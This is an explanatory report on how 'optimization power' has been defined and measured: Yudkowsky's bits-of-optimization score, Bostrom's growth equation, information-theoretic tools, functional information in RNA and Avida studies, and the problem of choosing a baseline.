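# Measuring optimization power: improbable outcomes, evidence for optimizers, and computational cost

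## What a measure of optimization power is supposed to do

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Such a process is called an optimizer, whether or not it has a mind, so chess programs, engineers and evolving populations of bacteria all count. The idea developed in writing about artificial intelligence, where it gave people a way to discuss what a machine can bring about without first settling whether the machine really thinks. It is now also studied in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems.

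The standard example is a Toyota Corolla, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in *Optimization* (2008). A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a car. Someone who tried one random arrangement per Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) would wait many times the age of the universe before getting even a wheeled wagon. The same point applies to larger parts. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a recognizable car without working air conditioning, which most drivers would like less. The Corolla is optimized, but it is not the best vehicle anyone could make from its atoms, since faster and safer designs exist.

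The example has three ingredients. The outcome space is the set of results that count as possible (here, the arrangements of the atoms). The preference ordering ranks those results from worse to better. The baseline is the probability distribution over results without the optimizer (here, a blind shuffle). The car is improbable only relative to this baseline, because once a car factory exists, cars are among its most likely products.

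Natural selection fits the same description. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats selection and human intelligence as special cases of optimization, because both hit very small targets in a large space. Selection has no plan, but variants that copy themselves more efficiently leave more copies, which implicitly ranks variants by how well they replicate. Selection produces rabbits by keeping helpful chance mutations and building on them for billions of years, whereas shaking atoms in a box would not produce one. The description is still an approximation, because sometimes gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, and there is no consistent ranking while a population goes through that cycle.

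### Three jobs for one phrase

Writers have wanted a measure of optimization power for three purposes, and a measure can serve one of them well without helping with the others. The first is to grade an outcome, such as how impressive an achievement a Toyota Corolla is. The second is to detect optimizers, so that someone who finds a strange object can tell whether it came from some process of design or selection. The third is to predict how fast a system will improve, especially an AI system that works on its own design.

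Suppose a lock has 1,048,576 settings, one of which opens it. Yudkowsky's measure takes the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the outcome achieved and counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach that probability. Each halving is one bit, so opening the lock scores 20 bits, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. A locksmith who knows the combination scores 20 bits with one turn of the dial, and so does a machine that tries a new setting every second and takes up to about twelve days. This is fair as a grade for the outcome, since the lock is open either way. But the score can't be used to predict how long the next lock will take, let alone how much better next year's machine will be. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if the measure ignores evaluations, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search.

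The same figure can fail to reveal anything. *Defining optimization*, an undated page on open problems in agent foundations, uses the case of a bottle of water. With the cap off, the water could end up almost anywhere; with the cap on, it stays in the bottle. For someone who wants the water in the bottle, and who takes the uncapped bottle as the baseline, the capped bottle could earn a very high score. Yet hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer. (The factory that made it is another matter.)

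Someone can also detect an optimizer without being able to grade what it made. Yudkowsky imagines a person finding alien machinery in space with cables that are flexible, high-temperature superconductors. The cables carry electricity extremely well, which alone points to an optimizer. But the finder may not know what the electricity is for, and so has no ordering by which to grade the machinery as a whole.

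To predict how fast AI will improve, a forecaster might instead count inputs such as researchers, chips and money, but these don't show whether a particular design is good. Yudkowsky objected to confusing inputs with results. When a senior AI researcher suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, it reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code should be counted as lines spent, not lines produced. Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization power by results, then dividing by the resources used. He calls the quotient intelligence, or efficient optimization. By this measure, evolution has great optimization power but little intelligence, because it needs a global ecosystem and enormous stretches of time to produce what it does.

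He did not keep to this scheme. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes the history of life as "optimization power in, and optimized products out", and says that natural selection exerted roughly constant optimization power on the hominid line. There the phrase means the effort that goes into a process rather than the result. A reader of his next post on the subject later admitted to having thought sloppily about power and effort for years. This reader proposed that power is what an observer sees in the world, regardless of how a mind conducts its search, whereas effort depends on which searcher does the work and what resources each step uses. Much of the dispute over whether anyone has defined optimization power comes from this double use.

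### From the 2008 posts to the complaint of 2014

Yudkowsky published *Optimization* on 13 September 2008 and *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October. The second post repeats the recipe for the score and adds a claim about evidence. Because the score measures how surprising an outcome would be without an optimizer, Yudkowsky argues that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers that produce them. He therefore uses the same number for the first two jobs, measuring how improbable an outcome is and providing evidence for an optimizer.

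Others soon used the phrase differently. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had found that definitions of intelligence tend to converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggested calling this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. It describes an agent across many situations, whereas Yudkowsky's score applies to a single outcome.

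In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, his word for how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. The equation is for the third job, prediction, and "optimization power" again refers to an input. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter containing the equation, explains this input as the effort that people or machines apply to improving the system.

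*What is optimization power, formally?* appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 18 October 2014, while that reading group was under way. The first of its three complaints was that Bostrom never defines the term. The poster had followed up every entry for it in the book's index and found only the growth equation, which explains one vague word with others. This is a little harsh, since "effort applied" is a meaning of sorts. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, makes the point more exactly by pointing out that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. No test could refute an equation between three quantities that nobody can measure separately, and the reading-group guide labels it "true by definition".

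The post's second complaint was that Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* only describes how one would infer anything in a Bayesian way (by updating probabilities on evidence) and applies this to the vague notion of an optimization process. This misreads Yudkowsky, because the passage the post quotes comes after an explicit recipe for computing a number. The post is more convincing when it adds that nothing in his account helps identify the pace of AI development, since the recipe measures outcomes and doesn't include time, resources or rate.

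The third complaint was that the whole discussion left out computational complexity, the theory of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The omission looked strange because informal talk about optimization power is full of references to speed and computing capacity. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had already raised a similar worry in a 2008 comment under *Optimization*. He objected that a tiny target in a vast space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty and optimization power are different things.

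The replies in 2014 did not settle the matter. One reply proposed regret as a measure, meaning the difference in payoff between the best possible strategy and the one in use. If the best strategy would earn 10 and the one in use earns 7, the regret is 3. One can also restrict the comparison to algorithms that finish within a set number of seconds. The same respondent doubted that any definition would fit every case without becoming trivial, since one could say that a clock optimizes keeping time and a rock optimizes lying around.

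*Defining optimization* reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and new meanings of "optimization power" keep appearing. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), "optimizing power" is a setting on a mathematical device the paper calls a Boltzmann optimizer. The paper's example has four states, A to D, with D the most valuable. At power 0, the device leaves their initial probabilities unchanged. At power 1, it makes both C and D more likely, and at power 10, it makes only D more likely. Here one chooses the power first and derives the outcome from it, whereas with Yudkowsky's measure one calculates the power from the outcome.

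### The mathematical tools

"Information" was also a vague word until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication gave it a unit and a scale that works in any setting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) asks whether the same can be done for optimization, and several of the proposed measures use Shannon's tools.

The simplest tool is writing probabilities in bits. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 is 1 bit, 1/8 is 3 bits and 1/1,024 is 10 bits. The logarithm keeps very small probabilities readable and turns multiplication into addition. For example, two independent events with probabilities 1/8 and 1/4 have a joint probability of 1/32, which is 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

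A preference ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. This is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain, but not always between gambles. One comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with five states ranked A < B < C < D < E. Gamble one gives a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D, while gamble two gives a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. The ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better, so the agent needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and lets it compare averages. If the utilities of A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, gamble one averages 2.4 and gamble two averages 3.0. If E's utility is 3.5 instead, the ordering is the same, but gamble two averages 2.1 and gamble one is better.

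John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. But the choices determine that function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Multiplying the first set of utilities by 10 and adding 7 changes the two gambles' averages to 31 and 37, but the same gamble still wins. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios between differences don't change, so the step from D to E is twice the step from C to D on both scales. A measure of optimization that changes when someone rescales the utilities is therefore suspect. Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimization power by the rate of change of utility. The 2014 post called his attempt at a formal definition promising but inconclusive.

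Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because its tosses are easier to guess.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average, under P, of log₂(P/Q). If P is the bent coin and Q is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.19 bits, which is the average number of extra bits per toss needed to record the bent coin's results in a code designed for a fair one. Swapping the two coins gives 0.21 bits, so the order of the distributions matters. The divergence also doesn't depend on preferences. A coin bent equally far toward tails is just as far from the fair coin, even if everyone wants heads.

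The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so it applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. A million heads in a row is exactly as improbable as any other particular sequence of a million fair tosses, but a one-line program prints it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, and no general procedure can compute it. Yudkowsky uses a related idea, minimum message length, to decide when something is worth describing as an optimizer. Stating what it wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what happens. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the description.

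## How improbable the outcome was: counting results at least as good

Yudkowsky's measure takes two inputs, a preference ordering and a baseline. An ordering alone shows whether a system is moving toward better states. But *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of notes on formalizing the subject, points out that an ordering doesn't easily show which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. That comparison needs something extra, typically a utility function or, as in Yudkowsky's measure, a probability distribution.

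The simplest case is a finite outcome space in which all N outcomes are equally likely. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, including that outcome itself, and call this number M. The baseline probability of doing at least as well is M/N, and the score in bits is

−log₂(M/N) = log₂(N/M).

Suppose there are eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, and the optimizer prefers higher numbers. If it brings about X7, it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because only one state in eight is at least that good. X6 scores 2 bits, because two states in eight (X6 and X7) are at least that good. X4 scores 1 bit, because four in eight are.

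| State achieved | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.415 |
| X4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.678 |
| X2 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.415 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.193 |
| X0 | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The count has to include the better outcomes as well as the one achieved. Each state has a probability of 1/8, so if we counted only the exact outcome, the worst state would score 3 bits, just like the best. Likewise, a blind shuffle of the Corolla's atoms is as unlikely to produce any one exact arrangement of scrap as any one exact arrangement of a working car.

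Ties count as "at least as good". If the optimizer ranks X7 first and X6 second but is indifferent among the other six states, then X7 and X6 still score 3 and 2 bits. Each of the other six scores 0 bits, because all eight states are at least as good as it.

If the outcomes are not equally likely, we add up the baseline probabilities of those at least as good as the one achieved, instead of counting them. If X7 would have happened half the time anyway, achieving it scores 1 bit rather than 3, so the score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In a continuous space, we integrate the baseline's probability density over the same set of outcomes and again take minus the base-two logarithm.

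For a continuous example, suppose a blindfolded thrower is equally likely to hit any point on a dartboard with a radius of 20 centimetres, and closer to the centre is better. A dart that lands 5 centimetres from the centre scores 4 bits, because 1/16 of the board is at least that close. At 2.5 centimetres the fraction is 1/64 and the score is 6 bits. Each halving of the distance adds 2 bits, so the score has no upper limit, whereas with eight equally likely states it cannot exceed 3 bits.

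A one-in-a-trillion outcome scores about 40 bits, but Yudkowsky expected most real achievements to be far less probable. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need vastly more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Nobody can calculate such a play's exact score, and Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that this is true of most real problems. He offers the formula as a gold standard, much as exact Bayesian updating is a standard for reasoning even though nobody can fully carry it out. One can still test the formula on cases small enough to calculate.

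### Entropy and the switch

Yudkowsky describes his score as "negentropy", the amount by which something's entropy falls short of its maximum. He gives the example of a switch that saves the world if it is set to 1 and ends the world if it is set to 0. You don't know which way it is set, so its entropy is 1 bit. You then force the switch to 1, whatever its earlier setting, and its entropy drops to zero.

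The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total physical entropy to fall, so at least one bit of entropy has to go somewhere else. You might radiate it into space as a single photon of waste heat. The photon's state is now uncertain instead of the switch's, but you care only about the switch. The world is therefore better by your preference ordering, even though total entropy hasn't fallen. The formula gives 1 bit of optimization for this, since only one of the two equally likely settings is at least as good as the one achieved.

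Yudkowsky thinks life is largely a matter of moving entropy out of the variables that living things care about and into ones they don't. This requires preferences that care about some variables and not others. Someone who cared as much about the exact state of every photon as about the switch would gain one bit of order in the switch and lose at least one bit elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that the second law would make optimization impossible for such a creature.

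The comparison with entropy is helpful, but entropy depends on how uncertain the switch is, not on which setting anyone wants. Suppose someone forces the switch to 0 instead, which ends the world. The switch's entropy falls by the same amount and a photon still carries the waste heat away, but the score is 0 bits because both settings are at least as good as the end of the world.

The score also differs mathematically from entropy. It is −log₂ p for a single event (an outcome at least this good), whereas entropy is an average over all the outcomes that might occur. This matters for a process whose results are uncertain, such as a machine that produces X7 half the time and X4 half the time. If the two halves of a mixture don't overlap, its entropy is the average of their entropies plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about which half one is in. Applying this rule to bits of optimization would give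 the machine 3 bits, which is the average of 3 and 1, plus 1. That can't be right, because a machine that produces the best state every time also scores 3 bits.

Leaving out the extra bit gives 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed X6. But an even chance of X7 or X4 might be much better or much worse than X6, depending on the sizes of the utility differences, which a ranking omits. Another possible fix is to treat every gamble over the eight states as an outcome and spread the baseline evenly over them. A guaranteed X7 is then a single point in a continuous space, and no other gamble is as good, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite.

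The formula therefore works best for a definite outcome. If a process is unreliable, we can run it many times and average the scores, but the average describes how highly the outcomes ranked, not the value of the gamble.

### What an idle process scores

A process that does nothing usually scores above zero, because only the worst possible outcome scores zero. Such a process leaves things as they would have been anyway, so its outcome is a random draw from the baseline, and most random draws are better than the worst case.

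In the eight-state example, each state comes up one time in eight. The eight scores in the table add up to 8.70, so the average is about 1.09 bits. For a continuous space, let u be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one drawn. One draw in ten lands in the top tenth of outcomes, one in five lands in the top fifth, and so on, which means that u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score is then

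∫₀¹ −log₂ u du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

With two equally likely states, one better than the other, the average score without an optimizer is 0.5 bits. This average rises toward 1.44 bits as the number of distinct ranks grows. Both figures follow from Yudkowsky's formula, though his post doesn't state them.

No single correction works for every task, because ties lower the idle average. The lock has 1,048,576 settings, one of which opens it. Someone who spins the dial once at random scores 20 bits if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.00002 bits. An average of 1 bit would therefore be far above the idle average for the lock, but slightly below it for the eight states. Comparing scores across tasks requires calculating each task's idle average and subtracting it. The subtraction also reveals sabotage, since a process that always brings about X0 scores 0 under the original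 formula but is 1.09 bits below the idle average.

Luck can produce high scores too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that intelligence can't influence results in fair roulette, but can influence them slightly in blackjack and a great deal in chess and Go. A roulette player who bets on one number out of 37 and wins scores log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, without any skill. Over many spins, the player's average falls to 0.14 bits, the same as an idle process. As long as the ordering ranks every pair of outcomes, an idle process has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of scoring k bits or more, so a 10-bit outcome should happen by luck no more than about once in a thousand tries.

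### Adding bits over several tasks

The bits of independent events add, and people who discuss the measure often assume that the scores for independent tasks do too.

Whether the bits from two tasks add depends on what "at least as good" means for the tasks together. Suppose each task has eight states, numbered from 0 (worst) to 7 (best), and an optimizer achieves the second-best state in both, for 2 bits each. If a pair of results counts only when it is at least as good in both tasks, then four of the 64 possible pairs qualify (6,6; 6,7; 7,6; and 7,7). The combined score is log₂(64/4) = 4 bits, the sum of the two individual scores.

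But most people accept a slightly worse result in one task for a better result in another. Suppose the optimizer adds the two utilities, so that (6,6) is worth 12. The pairs (5,7) and (7,5) are also worth 12, so six pairs are now at least as good as (6,6), and the score is log₂(64/6), or about 3.4 bits instead of 4. This calculation and the ones in the next table are original to this report.

| Results in the two tasks | Separate bits, added | Bits when utilities are summed |
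|---|---|---|
| Best and best (7,7) | 6 | 6 |
| Second best in both (6,6) | 4 | 3.4 |
| Best and worst (7,0) | 3 | 0.8 |
| Fourth best in both (4,4) | 2 | 1.2 |

The last two rows show that adding the separate bits can reverse the ranking of an optimizer that sums its utilities. The optimizer prefers (4,4), worth 8, to (7,0), worth 7, but the bits add up to 3 for (7,0) and only 2 for (4,4). The added score can therefore rise while the outcome gets worse by the optimizer's own standards.

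The gap also grows with the number of tasks. Second-best results in ten eight-state tasks add up to 20 bits, but the score is only about 12.5 bits if the optimizer sums its utilities. The score is lower because there are many ways to make up for a poor result in one task with a better result in another.

Another problem with adding bits is that tasks nobody touches also have scores, and these idle scores add up too. In a hundred untouched eight-state tasks, the separate scores total about 109 bits on average. If one instead ranks the hundred results together by their summed utility, the idle average never exceeds 1.44 bits, however many tasks there are. A large total of added bits is therefore impressive only if it is well above the idle total for the same tasks.

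When a robot repeats a task, its average score per round is a better guide to its strength than its total score, which measures how much it has done. Suppose a robot solves an eight-state puzzle and scores 3 bits. Each time someone scrambles the puzzle and the robot solves it again, it earns another 3 bits. After a thousand rounds it has 3,000 bits, but it hasn't become a thousand times more powerful. If another robot solves the puzzle only some of the time and otherwise reaches the second-best state, it will average between 2 and 3 bits. An observer would have to watch many rounds to estimate that average well.

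Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimizing once, when they built it, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. He uses this to explain why how much people admire something doesn't match the number of bits of optimization. Someone who sees an obvious way to write a program that solves many problems will be no more impressed by all its solutions than by the work of writing it.

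### Functional information in biochemistry

Biochemists use the same formula and call it "functional information." The biologist Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 to measure how complex a molecule has to be to do a particular job. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) gives the full definition and applies it to text, computer programs and RNA.

RNA is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four types, so there are N = 4ⁿ possible sequences of length n. If M of them perform a function, such as sticking to a certain molecule, at or above a chosen level, the functional information for that level is −log₂(M/N). Here the outcomes are sequences, ranked by performance instead of preference. Functional information is zero at the lowest level of performance, because every sequence reaches it. If a single sequence performs best, functional information at its level is log₂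 N, which is 200 bits for a chain of 100 nucleotides. If no sequence can perform the function, functional information is undefined.

A molecule's functional information is defined only for a given function. An RNA molecule that speeds up one chemical reaction may score well for that reaction and zero for many others. Similarly, an outcome's bits of optimization are defined only for a given preference ordering.

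The 2007 paper's introductory example is a ten-letter message telling a fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspelled versions. The paper estimates that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter strings would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. It gives the result as about 36 bits, although the arithmetic comes to 37. The difference hardly matters because the 1,000 is itself a guess. As the example shows, functional information is hard to measure because one has to know how well every possible string would work, not just the one that was sent.

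Computer programs are easier to test. The researchers used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. For this study they generated programs at random instead of evolving them, typically ten million at a time, from a set of 26 instructions. Among programs with lengths on the order of 100 instructions, about one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability measures about 10 bits. No program with fewer than five instructions could do anything useful. The smallest nonzero fraction that a sample of ten million can show is one in ten million, so this method can't measure much more than 23 bits.

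In Avida, the curve relating bits to performance had steps. The researchers counted how often each 300-instruction program carried out a certain logical operation, and found gaps just above 48 and 58 repetitions in every run of the experiment. They suggest that the programs fall into several unrelated families, each with its own maximum, so a whole family drops out of the count when the required performance passes that maximum. The curve had no such steps when they scored strings of random digits by how many 1s they contained, a measure in which the digits do not interact.

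Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, had already applied the idea to real molecules. They compared eleven different RNAs that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. Biochemists find such RNAs, called aptamers, by exposing a huge random collection of sequences to the target and keeping those that bind. They then copy these with some mutations and repeat. The baseline here is a physical collection of molecules, because the experiment starts with random sequences.

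The main result was that a structure that binds GTP ten times more tightly takes about 10 more bits to specify. Since there are four types of nucleotide, fixing one position takes 2 bits, so 10 bits is equivalent to fixing five more positions. A difference of 10 bits also means that the tighter binder is about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. The weakest and strongest of the eleven differ in binding strength by a factor of almost 900, which at this rate would correspond to about 30 bits. The researchers found a similar relation in two RNAs that join other RNA strands together.

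These figures are estimates, because nobody can test every possible sequence. Carothers and colleagues identified which variants of each aptamer still worked and used them to calculate how much of its structure had to stay fixed. But the definition of functional information counts every sequence that binds at least as tightly, including those with a different structure. Any such sequences that the researchers missed would make the true score lower. The researchers also noted that it was hard to decide how much information to assign to the paired stretches of RNA called stems. *RNACompress*, a later paper on compressing descriptions of RNA structure, used a simpler method and again found that tighter binders tend to be more complex, which supports the ranking but not the figure of 10 bits.

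A follow-up study suggests that the rule of 10 bits for each tenfold increase in binding strength may not carry over from one task to another. In *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, Carothers, Davis and colleagues compared one of the eleven GTP aptamers with an RNA that binds ATP, a similar molecule. The GTP aptamer binds its target about 80 times more tightly and needs about 45 bits instead of 35, whereas the rule predicts a difference of about 19 bits. This doesn't refute the rule, because the two RNAs bind different targets. They also found that many of the fixed positions never touch the GTP but hold the RNA in the right shape, so much of the extra information seems to go toward making the structure more stable.

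Other scientists have since given functional information a much larger role. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose a law of nature according to which the functional information of a system increases when the system is subject to selection for function. They mean this to cover the formation of elements in stars and the growing variety of minerals on Earth, as well as life. Part of the law is close to true by definition. Better performance can never have lower functional information for the same function and the same set of possibilities, so if selection improves performance, the score will generally rise. The more debatable claim is that stars and minerals undergo selection for a function at all. (The authors count simply lasting a long time as one.)

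The meaning of "functional information" has loosened as the term has spread. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, which takes up the proposed law, describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and carry out functions, whereas Szostak's quantity measures how rare such systems are among all possible ones.

### Achievement and ability

Yudkowsky's score also reflects an optimizer's resources, not just its ability. A foolish king who wants a palace can have one built, while a brilliant peasant who wants one stays in a hut. Measured by the same ordering and baseline, the king scores far more bits. Similarly, a crude search program running on computers all over the internet may outscore a much better program running only on Colossus, a British codebreaking machine from the 1940s.

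One of the first comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes optimization from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone benefits from the work of the engineers who designed it. This seems right, but it means the king's score isn't really his own, because his architects and masons did most of the work of finding an arrangement of stone that stands up. The formula doesn't separate their contribution from his.

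Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. The king's neighbours care about what he will do with his army, and the peasant's unused talent doesn't affect them. For people who live with the consequences, what a system actually does matters more than what it could have done with better luck or more money.

This defence is weaker when circumstances change. If a revolution puts the peasant on the throne, the old scores are a poor guide to what either of them will do next. Predicting that requires knowing how each performs in many different situations, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence.

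A system's score also depends on its preferences. Suppose a machine can bring about any state from X0 to X4 but nothing higher. If it prefers higher numbers, it will choose X4 and score 1 bit. A machine with the same abilities that prefers X4 to every other state will also choose X4, but it will score 3 bits because no other state is as good by its ordering. Scoring both machines by the same ordering avoids this difference, but then a low score may only mean that a machine was aiming at something else.

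## What would have happened without the optimizer: choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, but he offered no procedure for finding one. In an example with eight equally likely states, the baseline is given. For a real achievement, someone has to choose it, and the score can be zero under one baseline and infinite under another.

Alex Altair gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. If the samples could have ended up anywhere in the space containing both planets, their arrival is extremely improbable. It is less improbable if we count only the outcomes that the rocket's fuel allows, and even less improbable if we count only the orbits that pass through the launch site with that much energy. The same flight therefore gets a lower optimization score as we add more knowledge to the baseline.

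### Equal weight on every outcome

The simplest baseline gives every possible outcome the same probability. It needs a list of outcomes but no knowledge of how the world works, so anyone can raise the score by making the list longer.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong described an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller numbers. It prints 0. If the printer has ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same easy task, because there are more worse numbers it could have printed. Searching for the smallest prime above a million shows the same effect. The answer is 1,000,003 whether the search range ends at a billion or a trillion, but finding it scores about 30 bits in the first case and 40 in the second.

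A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of padding, a list containing the actual world and a huge number of worlds where the laws of physics break in different ways. If the list has 1,023 of these broken worlds, anyone who prefers the actual one to all of them scores 10 bits without doing anything.

Infinite lists cause a different problem, because no probability distribution gives every whole number the same weight. Considering only the numbers up to some limit and then raising the limit doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent wants the largest number it can think of and comes up with a million. As the limit rises, the share of numbers larger than a million approaches 100%, so the agent's score falls toward zero, as it would for any other number. If the agent instead wants a small number and prints 0, its score grows without bound.

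Equal weights are reasonable when a real process produces the outcomes about equally often, as in the biochemists' collections of random RNA.

### The world with the optimizer removed

An observer can instead use what would have happened without the optimizer as the baseline. Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. He puts the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. With equal weights on "tidy" and "untidy", it would score 1 bit.

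Padding has no effect here, because worlds with broken physics would almost never occur without the robot either. The baseline also reflects the surroundings. Another commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If a taco would turn up unaided with a probability of 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But the commenter thought that assigning those probabilities requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine.

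Removal also gives odd scores when there are several optimizers. Suppose two robots share the room and either one would tidy it alone. If we remove one, the other does the job, so each robot scores 0 bits, although the pair scores 11. If tidying the room takes both robots, each scores 11 bits, and their separate scores add up to twice the pair's score.

Armstrong's more basic objection was that an outcome in Yudkowsky's formula is a final state of the world, which includes whether the optimizer exists. The baseline covers only worlds without the robot, so it doesn't include a tidy room with a robot in it. To compare that outcome with the baseline, we have to declare that two worlds are the same apart from the robot. This is hard to do for a powerful optimizer, because it would have prevented most of the bad worlds. Armstrong concluded that the measure needs coarse-graining, which means sorting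 detailed states into broad classes and ignoring the differences within each class.

MacDermott's two classes, tidy and untidy, work well enough for matching worlds with the robot to worlds without it. But coarse-graining can't help if the goal concerns the optimizer itself. Suppose a robot's only goal is to exist. The probability that it exists in a world without it is zero, so it scores infinitely many bits just by existing. A rock would get the same score if we assigned it the same goal. One reply to Armstrong was to list the system's possible outputs instead of the final states of the world. The system is then present in every case, so we don't have to match worlds with it to worlds without it.

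Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, doubts that anyone can build the removal baseline without first finding the optimizer. He discusses Yudkowsky's example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. The baseline might be a driver who turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route leads to the airport, arriving scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 15.8 bits.

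Yudkowsky expects to reach the airport whichever way his friend turns at the next corner, because his friend knows the city. To get a baseline in which the friend drives at random, he has to ignore his friend's knowledge of the city while keeping his other beliefs about the streets and the car. He must first separate the friend from the rest of the world. Demski suspects that a written procedure for this would have to contain an "agency detector", so he sees the measure as a way to check agents that one has already located.

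This problem matters little to someone grading a known optimizer. It matters more in Yudkowsky's example of someone who finds alien machinery in space, because the finder doesn't know which part to imagine removed.

Other critics complain that a baseline exists only in the observer's mind. One commenter found it strange that people who write an optimization algorithm should consider its output less optimized than a stranger would, just because they know where it will end up. By that logic, an observer who knew everything would find no optimizers anywhere. Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present, so learning about the optimizer doesn't reduce it. MacDermott added that knowledge can also raise the score, since he assigns the robot more bits the surer he is that the room would have stayed untidy without it. He suggested that anyone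 who dislikes imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment by recording what happens to a messy room with the robot in it, then setting the room up the same way and recording what happens without the robot.

The experiment lets other people check the baseline, but the experimenter still has to decide what "the same way" means. If every atom started in the same place, the room without the robot would turn out much the same each time, and the robot would score either zero or infinitely many bits. A probability of 1/2,048 arises only if the trials differ, for example in who walks past the room. The experiment is also impractical for high scores, because without the robot an 11-bit event would happen about once in 2,048 trials and a 40-bit event about once in a trillion.

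### Doing nothing

The observer can also leave the optimizer in place and imagine that it takes some default action, usually doing nothing. This separates the effects of what the optimizer does from the effects of its presence. A sleeping guard may still deter some burglars, so a guard who stays awake gets credit only for preventing burglaries that would have happened if he had been asleep.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended this kind of baseline by arguing that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 seems to deserve a higher score than someone who already had $1,000,000 and left it alone. Altair gets a similar result by subtracting the bits of the starting state from the bits of the final state. In the eight-state example, moving from X4 to X6 scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit, staying put scores 0, and moving down scores less than 0. But a goalkeeper who protects a lead also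 scores 0 by this method, because the lead is the same at the end as at the start. He would get some credit if the baseline were a goalkeeper who stands still.

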